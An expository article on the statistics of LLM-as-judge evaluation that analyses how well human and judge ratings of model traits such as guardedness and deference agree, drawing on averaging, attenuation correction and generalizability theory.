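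Both approaches count differences in rater strictness as error, as they should when the raters change. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* used the consistency form, ICC(3,*k*), although its three evaluators also changed from excerpt to excerpt. That is harder to justify, because one excerpt could score higher than another only because its evaluators were more lenient.

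Sampling error is probably a larger problem than the choice of form. The 95% confidence interval, by the usual approximation for 300 responses with three ratings each, is about 0 to .32 for responsiveness and .31 to .53 for guardedness. The data narrowly support the claim that people agreed better about guardedness and verbosity than about the other traits, but they give almost no evidence about the order of responsiveness, deference and boldness.

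### Agreement between people and judges

To compare the groups, Contreras set the average human score for each response against the ensemble's score, and then did the same with each model's averages:

| Trait | Item-level ICC | Item-level *r* | Model-level *r*, same 300 responses | Model-level *r*, judge scores from all 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardedness | .51 | .60 | .78 | .63 |
| Verbosity | .45 | .45 to .60 | .53 | .53 |
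| Responsiveness | .42 | .42 to .60 | .62 | .59 |
| Boldness | .16 | .16 to .60 | .57 | .55 |
| Deference | .12 | .14 | .38 | .25 |

The paper gives the item-level *r* only for guardedness, which had the highest, and deference, which had the lowest. The ranges for the other three traits are inferred from other results in the paper. Each trait's ICC is the lower limit, because an agreement ICC is practically never higher than *r*. The upper limit is .60, because no trait had a higher *r*.

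The correlation (*r*) between human and LLM ratings rises from .60 for single responses to .78 for model averages on guardedness, and from .14 to .38 on deference. For every trait, the paper also gives an item-level ICC, which is a less suitable baseline for the model-level *r* because part of the difference may come only from the change of coefficient. For boldness, the item-level ICC is .16 and the model-level *r* is .57.

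For verbosity, the item-level *r* is between .45 and .60 and the model-level *r* is .53, so averaging raised the correlation by .08 at most and may have lowered it. The correlation rose by at least .02 for responsiveness and probably rose a good deal for boldness. If the ICC for boldness is about 15% below its item-level *r*, as it is for guardedness and deference, that *r* would be about .19.

The item-level figures describe agreement with the average rating of about three people, and agreement with one person would be lower. For guardedness, multiplying by $\sqrt{.20/.43}$, the square root of the ratio of one person's reliability to the average's, reduces the correlation from .60 to about .41. Two people's guardedness ratings correlate at only about .20, so the judge ensemble's correlation with one person was about twice as high as another person's. For deference, the same calculation gives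 .09 for the ensemble and one person, and .08 for two people, so neither the ensemble nor another person predicts a person's rating well.

The responsiveness figures also give a reason to doubt the human ICC of .18. If people's errors are random, an average with a reliability of .18 should correlate with any other measure at no more than $\sqrt{.18}$, or .42. The human–judge correlation for responsiveness is at least .42, which would require a judge ensemble with no error. The true reliability of the human averages is probably somewhat higher than .18, which is consistent with the wide confidence interval.

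### Why the model-level values differ

The two model-level columns use the same human scores but average the judges' scores over different sets of responses. In the column with .78 for guardedness, each model's judge score covers only the responses that people also rated, while in the column with .63 it covers all 100 of the model's responses. The values in the .63 column have a mean of .51 across the five traits, the figure given in the paper's abstract.

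Restricting the judges to the responses people rated raises agreement because both scores then share the same sampling error. For example, people rated only seven responses from Claude Haiku 4.5, and none came from the prompts for responsiveness or boldness. Those prompts include requests for a fairy tale or a Mother's Day card, on which a model would rarely be guarded. Haiku's average guardedness is therefore likely to be higher on the remaining prompts than on all 20. If the judges average the same seven responses, their score is too high for the same reason, so it agrees with the human score. Averaging all 100 responses brings their score closer to the model's general behaviour but further from the human score.

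So .78 is the better estimate of how closely a judge ensemble's model scores would match people's on the same material. A value of .63 is the better starting point for estimating how well the judges' full evaluation matches people's view of a model, though it is probably too low because the human averages come from few responses and contain considerable random error. Both values are also imprecise because there are only 25 models.

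The columns differ by .15 for guardedness and .13 for deference, but by .03 or less for the other three traits. Guardedness probably depends heavily on the prompt, so it matters a lot which prompts a model's sample includes. The figure for verbosity is the same in both columns, perhaps because a wordy model tends to be wordy whatever the prompt.

### The effect of choosing responses by judge score

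Contreras sampled the 300 responses from groups divided by model family, by the trait the prompt was for, and by whether the judges' score was in the low, middle or high third. This ensured that people saw, for example, clearly guarded and clearly unguarded responses as well as typical ones. But it also widened the range of scores. Contreras warns that this raises the agreement figures, and that they apply only to these 300 responses.

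This is restriction of range in reverse. Let $r$ be the correlation in the full collection, and let $u$ be the standard deviation of the judges' scores in the sample divided by their standard deviation in the full collection. If the relation between the scores is a straight line with even scatter around it, the correlation in the sample is

$$r' = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1+r^2(u^2-1)}}$$

If scores were spread 30% more widely in the sample than in the full collection ($u = 1.3$), a correlation of .50 in the full collection would become .60 in the sample. The guardedness value could therefore be a correlation of .50 that the sampling raised. Weak correlations rise less in absolute terms, so .11 would become .14.

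The real value of $u$ could be smaller than this. Choosing responses by thirds widens the range of scores only when the three groups are unequal in size, since equal draws from equal groups reproduce the original spread. Unequal groups easily arise on a five-point scale with many ties. If most responses have the lowest guardedness score, highly guarded ones are rare in the collection but common in a sample that takes equal numbers from each group. The judges' guardedness scores seem to be bunched, which suggests that the range widened most for this trait.

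The selection would also raise the human ICCs, because people too find it easier to agree on responses that clearly differ. It doesn't affect the judges' ICCs, which come from the unselected collection. The difference in reliability between one person and one judge is therefore, if anything, larger than it appears in the earlier table.

For model averages, the effect could be the opposite. A sample with similar numbers of low and high scorers from each family makes the families look more alike than they are, which would lower the correlation across models. This may be another reason the human averages match the judges' full averages less well.

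### Why agreement is lowest for deference

People and LLM judges agree most about guardedness and least about deference, both for single responses and for model averages. Agreement among the judges follows the same pattern. The obvious explanation is that some traits are easier to see in the text. A reader can rate verbosity by looking for material the user didn't request, and guardedness by checking which parts of the request the model left undone.

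To score deference, raters must decide what counts as deferring. Suppose a model replies to the steak prompt that boiling will ruin the meat, explains how to sear it, and adds that the choice is the user's. One rater will score this low because the model offered its own judgment, and another will give it a middling score for leaving the choice to the user. A question about alligators contains no opinion or plan to defer to, yet raters still had to choose a number. Contreras suggests that the judges disagreed because deference depends on unstated norms of conversation, which may differ from one judge model to another.

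Random disagreement among the people does not explain the result on its own. They agreed with each other no better about responsiveness (.18) than about deference (.20), but their item-level ICC with the judges was .42 for responsiveness and .12 for deference. Responsiveness, or whether an answer fits the user's situation, is also a matter of opinion and hardly more concrete than deference. Yet it has the second-highest model-level correlation on the shared responses, ahead of verbosity, which should be among the easiest traits to see.

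Contreras is right to call the ordering "descriptive rather than interpretive". The study covers only five traits, with one statement for each, so a trait that is hard to judge looks the same in these data as a badly worded statement. The prompts could also have affected the ordering, if they led the models to differ a lot in guardedness and only a little in deference. A study could separate these explanations by rating the same responses on several deference statements, including narrow ones such as whether the model told the user the plan was a mistake.

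## Why averaging usually raises the correlation

In the 25-model study, averaging raised the correlation between people and LLM judges from .60 to .78 on guardedness, but by .08 at most on verbosity. A simple statistical model of ratings can explain both results. Averaging removes whatever varies from one response to the next, so the correlation moves towards the level of agreement between people and the judge about the models themselves. Averaging therefore raises the correlation a lot when that agreement is high, but when it is low, averaging barely raises the correlation and can even lower it.

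### The parts of a rating

Suppose that the human score $x_{ij}$ and the judge's score $y_{ij}$ of model $i$'s response to prompt $j$ are each a sum:

$$x_{ij} = \mu_x + a_i + p_j + u_{ij} + e_{ij}$$

$$y_{ij} = \mu_y + b_i + q_j + v_{ij} + f_{ij}$$

The $\mu$ terms are the overall means. The other terms come in pairs, one for people and one for the judge:

- **Model effects** ($a_i$ and $b_i$) are how far model $i$ lies above or below the average model, over all prompts.
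- **Prompt effects** ($p_j$ and $q_j$) are how much prompt $j$ raises or lowers the scores of all models. Almost any model is more guarded about magic mushrooms than about litter boxes.
- **Response-specific parts** ($u_{ij}$ and $v_{ij}$) belong to one answer. A model that is usually frank might balk at writing the scene about a fake driver's licence, for example. These parts also include any lasting quirk in how people or the judge read that answer.
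- **Random errors** ($e_{ij}$ and $f_{ij}$) are what would change if other people rated the same response, or if the same judge rated it again.

People and the judge may agree more about some of models, prompts and responses than about others. Let $\rho_m$, $\rho_p$ and $\rho_s$ be the correlations between $a$ and $b$, between $p$ and $q$, and between $u$ and $v$. The random errors are uncorrelated with each other and with all the other terms.

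### From single responses to averages

A correlation is a covariance (the amount by which two scores vary together) divided by the product of the two standard deviations. The covariance between the two model effects is $\sigma_{ab} = \rho_m\sigma_a\sigma_b$, and the same goes for $\sigma_{pq}$ and $\sigma_{uv}$. Over a large collection of responses, the item-level correlation is therefore

$$r_{\text{item}} = \frac{\sigma_{ab}+\sigma_{pq}+\sigma_{uv}}{\sqrt{(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_p^2+\sigma_u^2+\sigma_e^2)(\sigma_b^2+\sigma_q^2+\sigma_v^2+\sigma_f^2)}}$$

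Random error appears only in the denominator, so it can only lower the correlation.

Now let every model answer the same $n$ prompts once, and average each model's scores. The human average for model $i$ is

$$\bar x_i = \mu_x + a_i + \bar p + \bar u_i + \bar e_i$$

The model effect survives intact because it is the same in all $n$ responses. The average prompt effect $\bar p$ is the same for every model, so it shifts all the averages equally and has no influence on the correlation. The other two parts differ from response to response, and averaging divides their variances by $n$. It also divides the covariance between $u$ and $v$ by $n$. This gives

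$$r_{\text{model}} = \frac{\sigma_{ab}+\sigma_{uv}/n}{\sqrt{\left(\sigma_a^2+\dfrac{\sigma_u^2+\sigma_e^2}{n}\right)\left(\sigma_b^2+\dfrac{\sigma_v^2+\sigma_f^2}{n}\right)}}$$

As $n$ grows, every term with $n$ under it disappears, and the correlation tends to

$$\frac{\sigma_{ab}}{\sigma_a\sigma_b} = \rho_m$$

The limit, $\rho_m$, is the correlation between human and judge model effects, and it equals 1 only if humans and the judge agree perfectly about the models. If the judge has a lasting preference for certain models that humans don't share, $\rho_m$ is below 1, and adding more prompts of the same kind will not raise it.

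### A judge that agrees about models and one that does not

This example uses two invented judges. For both judges and the human raters, the model effects have a variance of .10 and the response-specific parts have a variance of .30. Prompt effects are zero for now. Human error has a variance of .45 after averaging two raters per response, and judge error has a variance of .20. The response-specific parts correlate at .5 between the human raters and either judge.

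The two judges differ only in how strongly their model effects correlate with people's, at .9 for one judge and .3 for the other.

For single responses, the total variance is .85 for people and .60 for either judge. The .9 judge's covariance with people is $.9\times.10+.5\times.30=.24$, so

$$r_{\text{item}}=\frac{.24}{\sqrt{.85\times.60}}=.34$$

With 12 responses per model, the covariance is $.09+.15/12=.1025$, the human variance is $.10+.75/12=.1625$, and the judge variance is $.10+.50/12=.1417$:

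$$r_{\text{model}}=\frac{.1025}{\sqrt{.1625\times.1417}}=.68$$

The same steps give the rest of this table:

| Responses per model | Weight on model effects | Weight on response-specific parts | *r* for the .9 judge | *r* for the .3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (item level) | .14 | .42 | .34 | .25 |
| 12 | .66 | .16 | .68 | .28 |
| 100 | .94 | .03 | .86 | .30 |
| No limit | 1 | 0 | .90 | .30 |

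Each correlation is a weighted sum of $\rho_m$ and $\rho_s$, with the weights given in the first and second weight columns. For single responses the two weights add up to only .56, because random error takes up the rest. As $n$ grows, nearly all the weight moves to the model effects. The judge with $\rho_m = .9$ therefore gains a lot and the judge with $\rho_m = .3$ gains almost nothing, even though both agree with people equally well about what is particular to each response.

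Given enough responses, averaging raises the correlation whenever $\rho_m$ is higher than the item-level correlation. It usually is, because single ratings contain so much random error that the item-level correlation tends to be low, and even mediocre agreement about the models exceeds it. For a judge with a $\rho_m$ of .1, averaging would lower the correlation with people from .22 for single responses to .15 with 12 responses per model, and towards .10 with more.

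A single study may not distinguish the .9 judge from the .3 judge. The formulas give the correlation over an unlimited number of models, but with only 25 models the observed correlation can differ greatly from that value by chance. At 12 responses per model, it would lie between about .38 and .85 in 95% of studies of the .9 judge, and between −.13 and .61 in 95% of studies of the .3 judge, so an observed value of .5 would be unsurprising for either.

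### Shared prompt differences

Real prompts do differ, and both people and LLM judges notice. Add a prompt effect with a variance of .40 to the example, identical for people and the judge. The .3 judge's covariance with people for single responses rises from .18 to .58, and the total variances rise to 1.25 and 1.00:

$$r_{\text{item}}=\frac{.58}{\sqrt{1.25\times1.00}}=.52$$

The model-level correlation on 12 common prompts is still .28, because the prompt effect shifts every model's average by the same amount. Averaging now lowers the correlation from .52 to .28, although the judge is no worse than before at rating responses or models. The item-level correlation of .52 came mostly from the judge's ratings tracking which prompts draw more guarded answers, and that doesn't help rank models.

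The within-prompt correlation fixes this by comparing the models on one prompt at a time and averaging the results. The responses in each comparison all answer the same prompt, so the prompt effect can't contribute. In the example, this brings the .3 judge back to about .25, and averaging gives only a small improvement, from .25 to .28. When each prompt has only a few rated responses, a steadier method is to subtract each prompt's average from its scores, separately for people and the judge, and then compute one correlation across all the responses.

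Contreras uses within-prompt correlations to compare models' descriptions of themselves with human ratings. Only verbosity had a reliably positive correlation, which averaged .22 and was positive for 13 of the 20 prompts. A fair amount of the .60 correlation for guardedness is probably due to the prompts, and within-prompt correlations between human and LLM ratings would show how much.

A pooled correlation is the wrong baseline for measuring how averaging affects the comparison of models, but it can be useful for other purposes. For example, a company that searches all its traffic for over-cautious answers benefits if the judge's scores reflect which topics attract them.

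Prompt effects cancel out of the comparison between model averages only if all models answer the same prompts. Suppose each model gets its own randomly drawn prompts, and people and the judge rate the same 12 responses per model. Both will then rate a model as more guarded if it happens to draw touchy prompts. This shared effect raises the model-level correlation from .68 to .73 for the .9 judge, and from .28 to .41 for the .3 judge.

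If the .9 judge's averages instead cover 100 responses per model, with the same 100 prompts for every model, they no longer share that luck with the human averages. The correlation between the two then falls from .73 to .64, even though the judge's averages have become more accurate. The loss of shared luck probably also explains much of the fall from .78 to .63 for guardedness in Contreras's study.

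### Averaging over raters and averaging over prompts

A model's average combines ratings from several people and responses to several prompts. The two kinds of averaging remove different things.

More raters per response reduce the random error $e_{ij}$ and leave everything else alone. In the example, one person's error variance is .90, which two raters reduce to .45. This is how the number of people affects the .9 judge's correlation with them, again without prompt effects:

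| People per response | Item-level *r* | Model-level *r*, 12 responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .27 | .61 |
| 2 | .34 | .68 |
| 10 | .44 | .75 |
| Unlimited | .49 | .77 |

Even an unlimited panel of human raters would raise the item-level correlation only to .49. Running the judge many times on each response and averaging its scores would remove its random error too, and raise the correlation to .60. The remaining disagreement is systematic, meaning that people and the judge rate the same responses differently and would do so again if they repeated the ratings.

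Averaging over more prompts per model also reduces random error, but it reduces the response-specific parts too, and these reflect real differences in behaviour. For example, one model might answer every question with mild caution, while another is frank about everything except drugs, where it refuses outright. Both might average 2.5 for guardedness. Their responses to questions about drugs would be very different, and human raters and the judge may well agree on that, but the averages lose both the difference and the agreement about it. For the .9 judge, response-specific agreement supplies .15 of the covariance of .24 for single responses, but only .0125 of .1025 after averaging over 12 responses.

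A model-level correlation therefore measures agreement about model averages rather than single responses, so it is not a cleaner estimate of the item-level correlation. The correlation between model averages can be .86 when the correlation between the error-free scores of single responses is only .60, as it is for the .9 judge.

Sampling several answers to the same prompt averages out the randomness in how a model generates text, but not the model's characteristic reaction to that prompt, which is in every sample. Contreras's 100 responses per model come from 20 prompts, so their average is a less reliable measure of the model than the average of 100 responses to 100 prompts would be.

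### Spearman's correction for attenuation

Random error lowers a correlation, an effect that the psychologist Charles Spearman called attenuation. In 1904 he published a formula that estimates what the correlation would be without it:

$$r_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{r_{xy}}{\sqrt{r_{xx}\,r_{yy}}}$$

Here $r_{xy}$ is the observed correlation, and $r_{xx}$ and $r_{yy}$ are the reliabilities of the two measures. The formula works because random error adds to the variances but not to the covariance. For the .9 judge, the reliability of single-response scores is $.40/.85=.471$ for the humans and $.40/.60=.667$ for the judge, so the corrected correlation is $.336/\sqrt{.471\times.667}=.60$. The observed correlation would approach this value as scores were averaged over more and more raters and repeated judge runs.

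Spearman (1910) reports that the formula met with much opposition, some of it from eminent authorities. He argued in its defence that a correlation has little scientific value if it depends on how efficiently the two things were measured. *An Introduction to the Theory of Statistics* points out that increasing the number of observations cannot lessen the attenuation. In the example, rating a million responses instead of a thousand would still give a correlation of .34 if each had only two human ratings. Measuring each thing more than once does help. With two measurements of each, Spearman's original version of the formula takes the geometric mean of the four correlations between a measurement of one thing and a measurement of the other, and divides it by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities.

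The textbook also states that the formula requires errors to be uncorrelated with the true values and with one another. Comparisons of human and judge ratings can easily violate this condition. Suppose a researcher wants to estimate $\rho_m$ for the .9 judge from 12 responses per model, and so treats everything except the model effects as error. The reliabilities are $.10/.1625=.615$ for people and $.10/.1417=.706$ for the judge, and the corrected correlation is $.676/\sqrt{.615\times.706}=1.03$, which is impossible because a correlation cannot exceed 1. This happens because people and the judge rated the same responses, so they share part of what the researcher called error. If they had rated different responses from the same models, the observed correlation would have been .59 and the corrected one .90, which is the right answer.

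If the goal is to replace human raters with an LLM judge, it makes sense to correct the correlation for noise in the human ratings but not in the judge's scores. The target is the rating a large panel would give, and the noise in a small panel lowers the correlation however good the judge is. The judge's noise shouldn't be corrected for because it will still be in the scores the user receives.

Contreras's estimates of the reliability of the human model averages make this possible. He randomly split each model's ratings into two halves, correlated the two sets of 25 averages, and adjusted the result to full length with the Spearman–Brown formula, repeating this 1,000 times. He used the estimates to correct the correlations between human ratings and the models' self-reports. Applied to the human–judge correlations, with judge averages from all 2,500 responses, they give:

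| Trait | Reliability of human model averages | Highest *r* a perfect judge could expect | Observed *r* | *r* corrected for human error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardedness | .62 | .79 | .63 | .80 |
| Responsiveness | .47 | .69 | .59 | .86 |
| Boldness | .50 | .71 | .55 | .78 |
| Verbosity | .31 | .56 | .53 | .95 |
| Deference | .31 | .56 | .25 | .45 |

The correction makes the most difference for verbosity. The observed correlation of .53 is close to the highest value that the human averages allow, so averaging may have had a small effect on this trait more because the human scores are noisy than because humans and LLM judges disagree about which models are wordy. The correlation for deference stays well below those for the other traits even after the correction.

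These corrected values are rough. The 95% interval for the observed verbosity correlation runs from .11 to .82, and dividing its ends by .56 gives a range from .20 to well above 1. The reliabilities are also uncertain. Two people's ratings of the same response often fell into different halves, so the halves partly shared the same chance selection of responses. This overstates how reliably the human averages measure the models in general, so the corrected values are probably somewhat too low.

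In *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, Schumacker advises reporting corrected values above 1 as 1.0, and summarises several cautions by the psychologist Paul Muchinsky. A corrected correlation is not directly comparable with an uncorrected one, is unsuitable for significance tests, and does not improve the quality of the measures. The corrected .80 for guardedness therefore cannot be compared directly with another study's uncorrected .70, and a developer with human ratings as sparse as these still has to work with the uncorrected correlation of .63.

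### Aggregation in psychology and sociology

Psychologists worked through much of this before language models existed, in a dispute over whether personality traits are real. Critics had pointed out that what a person does in one situation only weakly predicts what the same person does in another. Seymour Epstein answered, in a series of papers from 1979 onward, that single acts are the wrong thing to correlate. *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency* summarises his finding that, for several kinds of response, reliability rises as a researcher averages over more occasions. The textbook chapter *The Person-Situation Debate* explains that people are sometimes a little shyer than usual and sometimes a little less shy, and that these variations tend to cancel over many occasions. The chapter adds that someone who calls a person friendly usually means how that person acts over time,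 which is also what matters when choosing a roommate or an employee. Similarly, a developer who calls a model guarded generally means how it behaves across many responses.

J. Philippe Rushton, Charles Brainerd and Michael Pressley stated the idea in general form in 1983 as the principle of aggregation, which holds that the sum of several measurements is a more stable and unbiased estimator than any one of them. The sum is more stable, but it is less biased only if the errors differ from one measurement to the next. A judge that overrates one developer's models on every prompt will overrate their averages by the same amount.

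Critics of Epstein's approach objected that a person may behave consistently from week to week only because the same situations keep coming up, in which case the average reflects the situations as much as the person. The same objection applies to model ratings. Giving every model the same prompts partly addresses it, since no model can then look guarded merely because it received more sensitive questions, but the ranking still might not hold on other prompts.

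Sociologists, by contrast, treated averaging as a source of mistakes. *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (Robinson, 1950) used the 1930 United States census to compare correlations for groups and for individuals. Across the nine census divisions, the percentages of Black residents and illiterate residents correlated at .946. The correlation was about .77 across states and only .203 across individuals.

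In another of Robinson's comparisons, the correlation changed sign. Individuals born abroad were slightly more likely to be illiterate, with a correlation of .118, but states with more foreign-born residents had less illiteracy, with a correlation of −.526. Immigrants had tended to settle in states where the native-born population was more literate. The group effects therefore correlated negatively, while the differences between individuals within each state correlated positively. An LLM judge could likewise identify individual guarded answers and still rank the models in nearly the reverse of the human order.

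The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring something about individuals from a correlation between groups. According to *The Ecological Fallacy*, a worked reconstruction of an early example, the psychologist Edward Thorndike described the mistake in 1939 and the sociologist Hanan Selvin named it in 1958. For model ratings, the fallacy would be to take a high correlation between model averages as evidence that a judge can score single responses.

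Group correlations are still the right ones for questions about groups. *Ecological Correlation* cites a 1996 paper by David Lubinski and Lloyd Humphreys on this point and gives the example that group-level data on smoking and lung cancer are more useful for understanding the effect on public health than correlations between individual smokers. Ranking models means comparing groups of responses, and a judge with an item-level correlation of .34 can do it well. Whether it does depends on $\rho_m$, which can't be determined from the item-level correlation alone.

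## How many prompts, raters and judges a model score needs

The human averages in the 25-model study come from a median of 37 ratings per model. For these averages to reach a reliability of .80, a common target, each model would have needed about 91 ratings for guardedness and about 330 for verbosity. An LLM judge can easily supply that many ratings, but if it tends to overrate a particular model, that error stays in the average however many prompts it rates. Adding other judges reduces this error, while running the same judge again barely helps.

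### Human ratings per model

Contreras estimated the reliability of the human averages from random split halves, adjusted to full length with the Spearman–Brown formula. The same formula shows how many ratings a higher reliability would take. If the current reliability is $\rho$, the number of ratings has to grow by a factor of

$$K=\frac{.80\,(1-\rho)}{\rho\,(1-.80)}=\frac{4\,(1-\rho)}{\rho}$$

For guardedness, $K = 4 \times .38/.62 = 2.45$, and $2.45 \times 37$ is about 91.

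| Trait | Split-half reliability | Ratings per model for .80 |
|---|---|---|
| Guardedness | .62 | 91 |
| Boldness | .50 | 148 |
| Responsiveness | .47 | 167 |
| Verbosity | .31 | 330 |
| Deference | .31 | 330 |

Every rater scores all five traits at once, so the study needs enough ratings for the least reliable trait. Contreras paid participants about $380 in total, at $2.50 for a session of six ratings. At that rate, 91 ratings for each of 25 models would cost about $950, and 330 ratings each would cost about $3,400.

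The projection assumes the new ratings are like the old ones, with about three for each response. At that rate, 330 ratings would require 109 responses per model, but the collection has only 100, from 20 prompts. A study of verbosity or deference of this size would therefore need new responses, preferably to new prompts.

### Why verbosity has reliable responses and unreliable averages

Human raters agreed about equally well on how verbose and how guarded single responses were, with ICCs of .42 and .43. But the model averages were half as reliable for verbosity (.31) as for guardedness (.62).

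The item-level ICC counts any difference between responses as real, whether it comes from the model, the prompt or the particular run, but the reliability of model averages depends only on lasting differences between models. If most models give rambling answers about the fall of Rome and one-sentence answers about litter boxes, raters can agree well on every response and still find little difference between the models' averages.

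About 19% of the variance in one person's verbosity ratings comes from differences between responses. If all of that came from differences between models, 37 ratings per model would give a reliability of .90. The observed reliability is .31, so most of that 19% comes from something other than differences between models.

Even .31 is probably too high, because the two halves often share responses. If the 25 models did not differ in verbosity at all, this overlap alone would still produce a split-half reliability of about .29, according to a rough estimate based on the number of ratings and responses for each model. The estimate is the same for guardedness, where the observed reliability is much higher, and .12 to .17 for the other three traits.

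The human ratings alone barely show that the models differ in verbosity, but other data suggest that they do. The models' average human verbosity ratings correlate at .44 with their average response length in words and at .53 with the judges' average ratings, although both correlations are imprecise with only 25 models.

The overlap also affects how a study should distribute its ratings. After a rough correction for the overlap, 37 guardedness ratings of 12 responses have a reliability of about .53 as a measure of the model in general, not just of those 12 responses. The same number of ratings spread over 37 responses would have a reliability of about .60. To reach .80, a study would need about 134 ratings per model with three people rating each response, or about 100 with one person per response. Some responses would still need two or more ratings so that the study could measure how well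 the raters agree.

### How far to trust the corrected correlations

The corrected human–judge correlations given earlier do not account for error in the reliabilities, each estimated from only 25 models. If the reliability for verbosity were .20 instead of .31, the corrected correlation would be 1.19 instead of .95.

Sampling error in the observed correlations matters just as much. The calculation that gave a very wide range for verbosity has similar results for the other traits:

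| Trait | Corrected *r* | Range from the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | .95 | .20 to 1.47 |
| Responsiveness | .86 | .09 to 1.25 |
| Guardedness | .80 | .23 to 1.07 |
| Boldness | .78 | .35 to 1.09 |
| Deference | .45 | −.38 to 1.06 |

All five ranges extend above 1. For any of the traits, the judges' agreement with a very large human panel about the models could be anywhere from weak to almost perfect. The ranges would be wider if they included the uncertainty in the reliabilities.

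### Generalizability theory

The Spearman–Brown formula has one adjustable number, the number of ratings, while a study with LLM judges has at least three: the numbers of prompts, judges and repeated runs. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, extends the analysis behind the ICC to several sources of error at once.

Researchers first have every judge rate every model on every prompt, and estimate how much of the variance in ratings comes from each source. They then put these variance components into a formula with different numbers of prompts, judges and runs to predict how reliable other designs would be. One fairly large pilot study can therefore guide the design of many later studies.

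Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, applied this method to LLM judges. He collected about 350,000 judgments of 42 systems, each of which is one of 14 models with one of three prompt configurations. Nine judges scored every response three times for overall quality on a scale from 0 to 5. If each system counts as a separate model, the reliability of its average score is

$$E\rho^2=\frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_m^2+\dfrac{\sigma_{mp}^2}{n_p}+\dfrac{\sigma_{mj}^2}{n_j}+\dfrac{\sigma_{mpj}^2}{n_p n_j}+\dfrac{\sigma_e^2}{n_p n_j n_r}}$$

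for $n_p$ prompts, $n_j$ judges and $n_r$ runs. The variances are:

- $\sigma_m^2$: real differences between models, as the whole set of judges sees them.
- $\sigma_{mp}^2$: the model-by-prompt interaction. One model does unusually well on coding questions, for example.
- $\sigma_{mj}^2$: the model-by-judge interaction. One judge scores a particular model higher than the other judges do, on all kinds of prompts.
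- $\sigma_{mpj}^2$: a judge's particular reaction to one model's answer to one prompt.
- $\sigma_e^2$: changes in the score when the same judge rates the same response again.

The formula leaves out the difficulty of the prompts and the strictness of the judges, so $E\rho^2$ is a consistency coefficient.

### Why more prompts cannot replace a second judge

The formula divides the model-by-judge variance by the number of judges and never by the number of prompts. With one judge, all the other error terms shrink towards zero as prompts are added, and the reliability approaches

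$$\frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_m^2+\sigma_{mj}^2}$$

This is the ceiling for a single judge. On questions from MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chat models, Anand estimates it at .60 for a judge drawn from his panel of nine. The variance components he reports for MT-Bench give these reliabilities for other designs, with one run per judge:

| Judges | 30 prompts | 100 prompts | Unlimited prompts |
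|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .46 | .55 | .60 |
| 2 | .59 | .69 | .75 |
| 5 | .71 | .82 | .88 |
| 25 | .80 | .91 | .97 |
| Unlimited | .82 | .94 | 1 |

Two judges with 30 prompts are about as reliable as one judge with unlimited prompts. Adding prompts also has a limited effect on how small a difference a study can detect. With one judge and 30 prompts, two systems must differ by about 0.63 points on the five-point range for the difference to be statistically significant. Unlimited prompts would reduce this only to 0.47. Anand found 17 published improvements on MT-Bench. Their median was 0.17 points after conversion to his scale, and all 17 were too small for one judge to detect under his rubric.

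Anand advises evaluators to spend money on judges before prompts. The table supports this only up to a point, because adding judges does not reduce the model-by-prompt variance. With 30 prompts, it takes 25 judges to reach .80, and even an unlimited panel would reach only .82. With 100 prompts, five judges are enough, and the total falls from 750 ratings per system to 500. In Anand's own calculations of the best use of a fixed budget, both numbers also rise with the budget. For MT-Bench, the best split is 30 prompts and four judges for 120 ratings per system, and 108 prompts and ten judges for 1,080.

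In Contreras's study, between 15 and 48 people rated each model, so one person's liking for a model has little effect on its human average, but there are few human ratings overall. The judges rated 100 responses per model, but only two or three judges rated each model. If one of them consistently overrates a model, much of that error remains in the ensemble's score.

### Which judges and which scale

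The ceiling of .60 depends heavily on the panel. Anand included a deliberately weak judge, an older model, and a second copy of one judge that he reached through a different provider. Without these three, the ceiling rises on all four of his prompt sets:

| Prompt set | Ceiling, nine judges | Ceiling, six current judges | Judges needed for .80, nine / six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anand's own set | .746 | .929 | 2 / 1 |
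| Arena-Hard | .792 | .918 | 2 / 1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | .706 | .829 | 7 / 3 |
| MT-Bench | .600 | .798 | 25 / 5 |

The last column assumes 30 prompts and three runs. Anand chose the prompts in his set because they separated systems well in a pilot, which partly explains the set's high ceiling. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2 are public test sets for chat models.

Anand treats the six current judges as the more realistic panel and concludes that a single one of them cannot reach .80 on MT-Bench with any number of prompts. The estimated ceiling of .798 is too imprecise to support that conclusion, because its 95% interval runs from .68 to .87 and the true ceiling could easily be above .80. The six judges also come from only two companies, and a more varied panel might disagree more.

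The range of models also matters, as it does for any ICC. When Anand compared the 14 underlying models instead of the 42 systems, the MT-Bench ceiling for the nine judges fell from .60 to .40. Over half of the variance between systems on MT-Bench came from the prompt configurations. When he kept only the systems built on ten leading models, the systems' share of the total variance on MT-Bench fell from 4.5% to 2.8%. Developers usually want to compare models of similar quality, so these ceilings are probably too high for their comparisons.

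Changing the rating instructions can help as much as adding judges. Anand repeated the MT-Bench ratings with the benchmark's own instructions, a scale from 1 to 10, and reference answers for the mathematics, reasoning and coding questions. For the same 38 systems, 33 prompts and eight judges, the share of variance due to real differences between systems rose from 4.8% to 8.4%, and the single-judge ceiling rose from .623 to .798. (The six-judge value is also .798, by coincidence.) With 30 prompts, the number of judges needed to reach .80 fell from 18 to three.

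He changed the instructions, the scale and the reference answers together, so the result does not show which of them helped. If the gain came mainly from the reference answers, it would not carry over to caution or deference, which usually have no reference answer. Clear descriptions of each score and a few scored examples are the closest equivalent.

### Asking which response is better

Pairwise comparison had the highest ceiling. Four judges compared the responses of 12 systems with those of GPT-4o mini on 24 prompts and chose the better response each time. Anand reduced the data to complete cases, which left 11 systems. The single-judge ceiling for their win rates was .986, with a 95% interval from .934 to 1. With one judge and 24 prompts, the reliability was .93.

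Part of this came from the wide range of systems, which included some from 2023. Without the 2023 systems, the ceiling was still .954 or .974, depending on which response came first. This is probably because judges use a scale in different ways, and some of those differences affect one model more than another. Choosing between two responses allows less of this variation.

In pairwise comparisons, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its response came first. This advantage varied from system to system, so every comparison should be run in both orders. Pairwise ratings of behaviour also show only how models differ from each other. A developer can learn that model A is more guarded than model B in 70% of comparisons, but not whether either is too guarded.

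### Judges that agree with each other

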